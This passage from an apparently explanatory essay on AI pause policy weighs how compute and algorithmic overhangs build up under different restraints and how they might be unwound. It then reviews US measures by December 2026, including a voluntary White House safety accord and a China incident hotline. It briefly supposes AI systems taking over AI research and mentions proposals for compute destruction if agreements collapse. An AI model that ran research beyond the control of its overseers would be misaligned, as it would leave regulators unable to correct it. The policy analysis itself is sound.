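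log(16) / log(12) = 1.12 years, or about 13 months

| What keeps growing during a two-year pause | Stored progress | Delay left after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Neither chips nor algorithms | None | 24 months |
| Algorithms only | 11 months | 13 months |
| Chips only | 13 months | 11 months |
| Both | 24 months | None |

These figures leave out the time needed to train a model with the stored inputs. Even in the last row, the capability arrives no earlier than it would without the pause, but there is less warning. Thirteen months of progress might arrive in a three-month training run. If a safeguard takes 12 months to build and nobody can start it until the run begins, it would then be nine months late.

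The size of the overhang depends on the kind of restraint. Lifland warns that delaying training runs without slowing research creates a "software overhang", in which unused ideas build up and China might steal them before anyone uses them. A threshold rule that blocks training but not research has this problem. A cap on all research compute slows the search for ideas, but the company could later take back the chips that serve its customers. If it raised research's share of its compute from 15 per cent to 64, it would suddenly have more than four times as much for research. A waiting period builds up less overhang, because each new model becomes available for research after a fixed time. A permanent freeze on the models used for research would build up more the longer it lasted.

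One reply is to lift the restraint gradually. Raising a cap from 15 to 64 per cent over two years would increase research compute by about 6 per cent a month, on top of any growth in the company's total compute. This works only if the regulator is still in control at the end. If an international agreement collapsed, there would be no time for a gradual exit, and the unused compute could then feed very fast progress. For that case, the AI Futures Project has proposed what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Some supporters of a pause answer that a successful one would also stop the growth of compute and algorithms, and would last until experts agreed on how to proceed safely. That would prevent an overhang, but only if the pause held, which critics doubt.

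The objection also conflicts with the fear of an AI winter. If a pause drove investors away, companies would stop buying chips and much less compute would accumulate. Either outcome is possible, but a critic can't count the full harm of both.

Progress without restraint may not be steady either. If AI systems take over AI research, the fastest jump could come from letting them continue at full speed. Whether an overhang does more harm than such a jump depends on how people use the time they gain from a pause. A government that finished its 12-month safeguard during the pause would be ready before the jump. The overhang does the most harm to preparations, probably including some safety research, that people can't begin until they have seen the new models.

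### What governments have done by December 2026

The American government has encouraged companies to supervise AI development more closely, but has not limited its speed. President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the accord is only "morally binding" and leaves room for federal legislation.

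None of the terms in these accounts caps research compute, delays new models or specifies a capability at which a company must stop. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums them up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The White House has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline could help each side learn about an accident, but it doesn't commit either side to slowing down. Amodei's proposals are an early outline and not yet a bill. He supports three existing bills, but Mowshowitz presents them as ways to restrain China.

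Politicians may want to act before anyone has agreed on a design. In an AP-NORC poll that josefely cites, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. Leicht expects that politicians who become alarmed will use blunt measures, such as closing a company or banning new models, if nobody has prepared better ones. The independent audits in the White House accord could help prepare better measures if the auditors also checked how much compute goes to research.
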